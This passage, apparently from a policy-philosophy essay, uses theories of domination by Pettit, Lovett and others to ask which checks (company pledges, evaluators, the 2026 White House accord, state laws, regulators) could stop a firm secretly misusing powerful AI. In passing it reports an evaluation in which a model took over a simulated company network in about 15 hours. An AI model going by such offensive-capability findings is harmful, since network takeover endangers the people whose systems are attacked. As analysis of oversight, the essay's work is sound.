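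In Lovett's own example, a ruling group holds most of the power in a society and uses it over everyone else without restraint. The others are too weak to challenge the group's position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The group agrees because it expects the rules to favour it anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination, since members of the group can no longer do whatever they like to other people.

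Racial segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa make this hard to accept. Lovett accepted that such regimes might stop dominating people if officials kept strictly to explicit rules, although they would still be oppressive in other ways. His critics reply that the ruling group made the rules by consulting only its own members. McCammon's work helps to explain what each side gets right. If a law lets a man put his neighbour in the stocks but not whip him, the man no longer decides alone what happens to his neighbour. But the same law may strengthen the group he belongs to if nobody outside that group helped write it.

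Rules work best against power that someone holds personally. The encyclopedia, drawing on Blunt, gives the example of a man with a huge stockpile of weapons whose neighbour has none. The firm's leaders start out like this man because their power comes from machines in their own buildings. They would become more like a ruling group if they could shape AI laws, for example because nobody else knew enough to draft them.

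Lovett asked for even less in *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), where he wrote that "any sort of public constraint" on one person's ability to frustrate another's choices might reduce domination. The word "public" matters especially in variant D, where the regulator knows about the lead and citizens don't. Suppose a published law requires every developer to report dangerous systems to a regulator, which keeps the reports confidential. Citizens know the rule but not the facts about any one firm. That should satisfy Lovett. It could also satisfy Pettit, if citizens can vote out the government that appoints the regulator and can challenge its decisions in court. But if the regulator's powers are secret as well, citizens can't hold it to any rules.

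Neither writer counts the leaders' goodwill as a check. Pettit makes an exception only for an inner obstacle that disables a person, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Engineers could build something with a similar effect into a firm's AI, such as a lock that opens only when two outside bodies both turn their keys. If the leaders could not remove the lock, they would have given up some of their power, which they do not do by merely promising not to use the AI.

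### If the leaders changed their minds

We can ask the same question about every restraint on a real AI developer: if its leaders decided tomorrow to use their systems against people, who would know in time and be able to stop them? There might not be much time, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated company network.

Many developers have written their own safety policies. Anthropic's once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change may have been sensible, because a pause by one company could let another overtake it. It also seems to leave room for a pause by a company that is well ahead,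 as the firm in variant A is. But Anthropic wrote the pledge, judged when it applied and then removed it, and outsiders could criticise the company but had no power to stop it.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It announced a wider pause in late September, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. These pauses may well have made people safer. They are evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were willing to do, but OpenAI decided when each pause began and what would end it.

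Companies sometimes create a separate body to judge them. Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about what users could post, and the board eventually received more than $200 million. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) recalls that Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech in January 2025 without consulting or warning the board. She concludes that a company that sets up a body to judge it still controls which decisions that body can examine and when its work will end.

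Outside evaluators who work inside a developer have a better chance of learning about misuse in time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Four organisations now have agreements to assess some of OpenAI's work. An evaluator who could see how staff were using the best systems might notice misuse within hours, but she would then have to tell someone with the authority to stop it. She is a weak check if her contract forbids that, or if the company can end the contract when she becomes inconvenient. Stanger similarly doubts that universities can govern AI companies, because they increasingly depend on those companies for computing power and research credits.

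Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord combines several of these ideas. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

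The board committee is the most useful of these for citizens in variant A, because it might stop a chief executive who acted alone. On the Can Do test, he would have no power over citizens if the committee would block him. But nobody could use the accord to stop a chief executive and a board who agreed, and citizens don't choose either of them.

The accord also deals mainly with AI that acts in ways its company did not intend, rather than with a company's deliberate misuse of it. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies need controls so that their technology "behaves as intended" and does not hack other systems "in unintended ways". A model that breaks into a bank because the chief executive told it to is behaving as he intended. An auditor could therefore approve all the firm's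 controls in variant A and have no reason to mention that its leaders could use the systems against anyone they liked.

### What the law requires

A law can give someone the right to act against the leaders' will. The police already have this right if the leaders break into a bank's computers, but in variant A they cannot know that the firm is able to break in.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to creating variant D. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. A public agency may therefore learn something about systems that nobody else outside the company has seen.

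However, the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and three months is more than a hundred times as long as Astra's typical attack. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A firm that could quietly shut any one citizen out of her bank account might therefore have nothing to report, even though she would be at its mercy.

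New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), although developers had to register with the state from November. Registration shows officials which companies build the most advanced models, but doesn't by itself show what any unreleased model can do.

Illinois has also passed a law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A duty to report incidents is valuable after an accident, but it can't expose a power the firm hasn't used, because there is no incident to report.

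The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Its preamble exempts a company that uses its own model only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The firm in variant A appears to be exempt until its leaders use the model against someone. It would then lose the exemption, but a regulator could only respond to harm already done.

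*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, mainly through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), none of which is a statute.

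The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, could strengthen or weaken outside checks on the firm. The version its sponsors introduced in July would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main ways an outsider might learn about a hidden lead. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

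That requirement could apply to the firm in variant C, whose systems only speed up its research, before it became the firm in variant A. But the bill is still a proposal, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that the full text of the rewrite was not yet public.

### A regulator with power of its own

Suppose a legislature goes further, as in variant D, and creates a regulator that knows about the lead and can stop the leaders. Citizens then have to worry about the regulator. Pettit says a state could dominate its citizens if it could force them to live within its borders, single out particular people instead of treating like cases alike, or impose whatever laws it wanted on everybody. An AI regulator could easily acquire the power to single people out. If officials approve a developer's customers one by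 one, as Altman said the American government would do with one OpenAI model, they can approve a friendly newspaper and keep a critical one waiting.

Pettit's safeguards are general and stable laws, independent courts, elections, and the right to challenge officials in court, in the media or in the streets. He proposes a tough-luck test to decide whether they are adequate. If the government decides to build a prison near your house, you should have good reason to think that you were unlucky, and that the system, working properly, would have reached the same decision even if nobody in office disliked you. Similarly, a clinic that loses access to an AI model should be able to look up the rule and see that officials applied it to other clinics too.

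Citizens can't check whether officials are following the rules when the rules themselves are secret, though officials may need some secrecy to prepare for a dangerous model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. Stanger reports that the National Security Agency selects the models through a classified process, and that the government has shown the detailed framework to a handful of companies but will not publish it. She compares this with China, where officials also review models before release and negotiate the real terms in private.

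The scheme might also not cover the firm in variant A. Participation is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring says the scheme is meant to scrutinize models before their public release, but this firm has no plan to release anything. If the firm did take part, officials might gain some of its power. An intelligence agency that can run a company's hacking model without safeguards for a month may be able to do to citizens whatever the company could.

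*Domination and enforcement* argues that no state could free people from domination completely. Republicans think that even a society of decent people would need a state, because without one its members would still depend on their neighbours' decency. But a state also depends on police officers, judges and ministers being willing to do their jobs. To remove the domination, it would have to give people control over the powerful that did not depend on anyone's willingness to cooperate, and the paper argues that no state can do this. It concludes that the case for having a state depends on how people actually behave, not that we should get rid of the state.

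If that is right, we have to defend a regulator by showing that the firm and the regulator are less likely to go wrong together than the firm is to go wrong alone, which is how liberals already reason. We can't defend it by claiming that citizens would no longer depend on anybody's will.

Pettit might reply that a democracy can make its officials answer to the people as a whole. Kolodny objects that the people could then harm someone just by lifting their check on the state. Pettit answers that citizens have shared plans for restraining a government, such as voting it out, but no shared plan for ceasing to restrain it. Similarly, drivers can all keep to the rules of the road because each expects the others to, but they have no way to decide jointly to abandon those rules.

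A small regulator isn't a sufficient check on its own, because its five commissioners could vote to ignore what the firm is doing. Citizens would be safer if the firm had to report to several bodies, such as a regulator, a parliamentary committee and a panel of judges, and if each could act without the others' permission. More people would then know the firm's secrets, and one of them might leak or misuse them. That risk seems reasonable if the firm shares a description of what its system can do to people, but it may not be if the firm shares a copy of the system.

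Stanger would rather rely on civil society than on companies or security agencies. She proposes that public libraries and other local institutions run modest AI systems of their own, under charters that expire unless a local board renews them. People could also switch providers and take their data with them. She estimates that a full American version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. The plan would give people more control over the AI they use, but it would do little for citizens in variant A, who are not the firm's customers and so cannot leave it for another provider.

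### Announcing, sharing or giving up the lead

The firm could also end its hidden lead without a regulator, most simply by announcing it, which turns variant A into variant B. Legislators could then pass laws and banks could look for weaknesses in their software, so an announcement may lead to a check. But on the day of the announcement, the firm's leaders can still do everything they could do the day before. Stanger accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners, but she objects that a company made such an important decision alone.

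If the firm gave its systems to everyone, it would have no lead. Citizens might then be like Schmidt's two equally matched gunslingers, a case he calls mutual domination. Republicans had usually assumed that one person can dominate another only by being more powerful. Lovett once made this part of his theory, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since dropped the requirement because of Schmidt's arguments. If Schmidt is right, a country where anyone can lock anyone else out of a bank account has millions of dominators instead of a few.

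The citizens would not be equally matched either. Each of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's network cost about $168, so a rich company could afford thousands of them, while a warehouse clerk could afford perhaps one. Criminals would also get the systems on the same day as the banks.

A more careful firm would first give access to people who have something to defend. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for defensive security work, and Stanger proposes requiring anyone who wants the most dangerous capabilities to prove who they are. If the banks used the firm's systems to find and repair their own weaknesses, the firm would lose some of its power over their customers without anyone having to control it. The banks might be able to attack other people in the meantime, so somebody would need to watch them too. The repairs also wouldn't reduce the firm's ability to deceive people.

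Finally, the leaders could delete the systems. On Pettit's account, this would immediately end their domination of citizens, leaving only the risk that someone else will build the same thing. That risk may be serious if a rival is six months behind and has worse leaders. But anyone with unchecked power can claim that a worse person would otherwise have it. Citizens would need evidence about the rival from someone other than the firm, and they can't ask for any while the lead is secret.

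### Which remedies a liberal would prefer

A liberal who follows Carter and Kramer would compare these remedies by how much interference citizens could expect under each. The invented firm Summit, for example, could close 80 of a citizen's 100 options and has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What Summit does with its systems | Options at risk | Chance of misuse in a year | Expected loss of options in a year |
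|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them secret | 80 | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Announces them | 80 | 0.08% | 0.064 |
| Tells a regulator | 80 | 0.05% | 0.04 |
| Helps banks and others to repair their software | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Gives them to everyone | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Deletes them | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4 |

The regulator's row combines a 0.02 per cent chance that Summit will still misuse the systems with a 0.03 per cent chance that officials will. In the table, if Summit gives the systems to everyone, a thousand people each have a one in ten thousand chance of turning on this citizen. If Summit deletes the systems, there is an even chance that a reckless rival will build the same ones and, if so, a 1 per cent chance each year that the rival will misuse them.

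On these figures, a liberal would want Summit to help with repairs and tell a regulator, which would reduce the expected loss to 0.01. Deleting the systems would be five times as bad as keeping them secret, and would be better only if the rival had less than a one in ten chance of building them.

The liberal's support for a regulator also depends on how likely its officials are to misuse the systems. If that chance rose above 0.08 per cent, the citizen would be better off if Summit told nobody. Courts and published rules make misuse by officials less likely, so a liberal has as much reason as a republican to want them.

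Republicans and liberals would agree about the repairs, which remove part of the power and make interference less likely. They are most likely to disagree about deletion. Pettit can say that deletion frees citizens from a master they actually have, while the liberal sees it as trading a small risk for a larger one. Pettit need not recommend deletion, because he also cares how likely a new master is to appear. But he has to admit that citizens lose something real each day that Summit keeps its power to protect them from a rival.

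Followers of Mill would also weigh the burden a check would place on the people who own and run the firm. Like the poison register, a duty to report would let them carry on with their work, while breaking up the company or seizing its computers would not.
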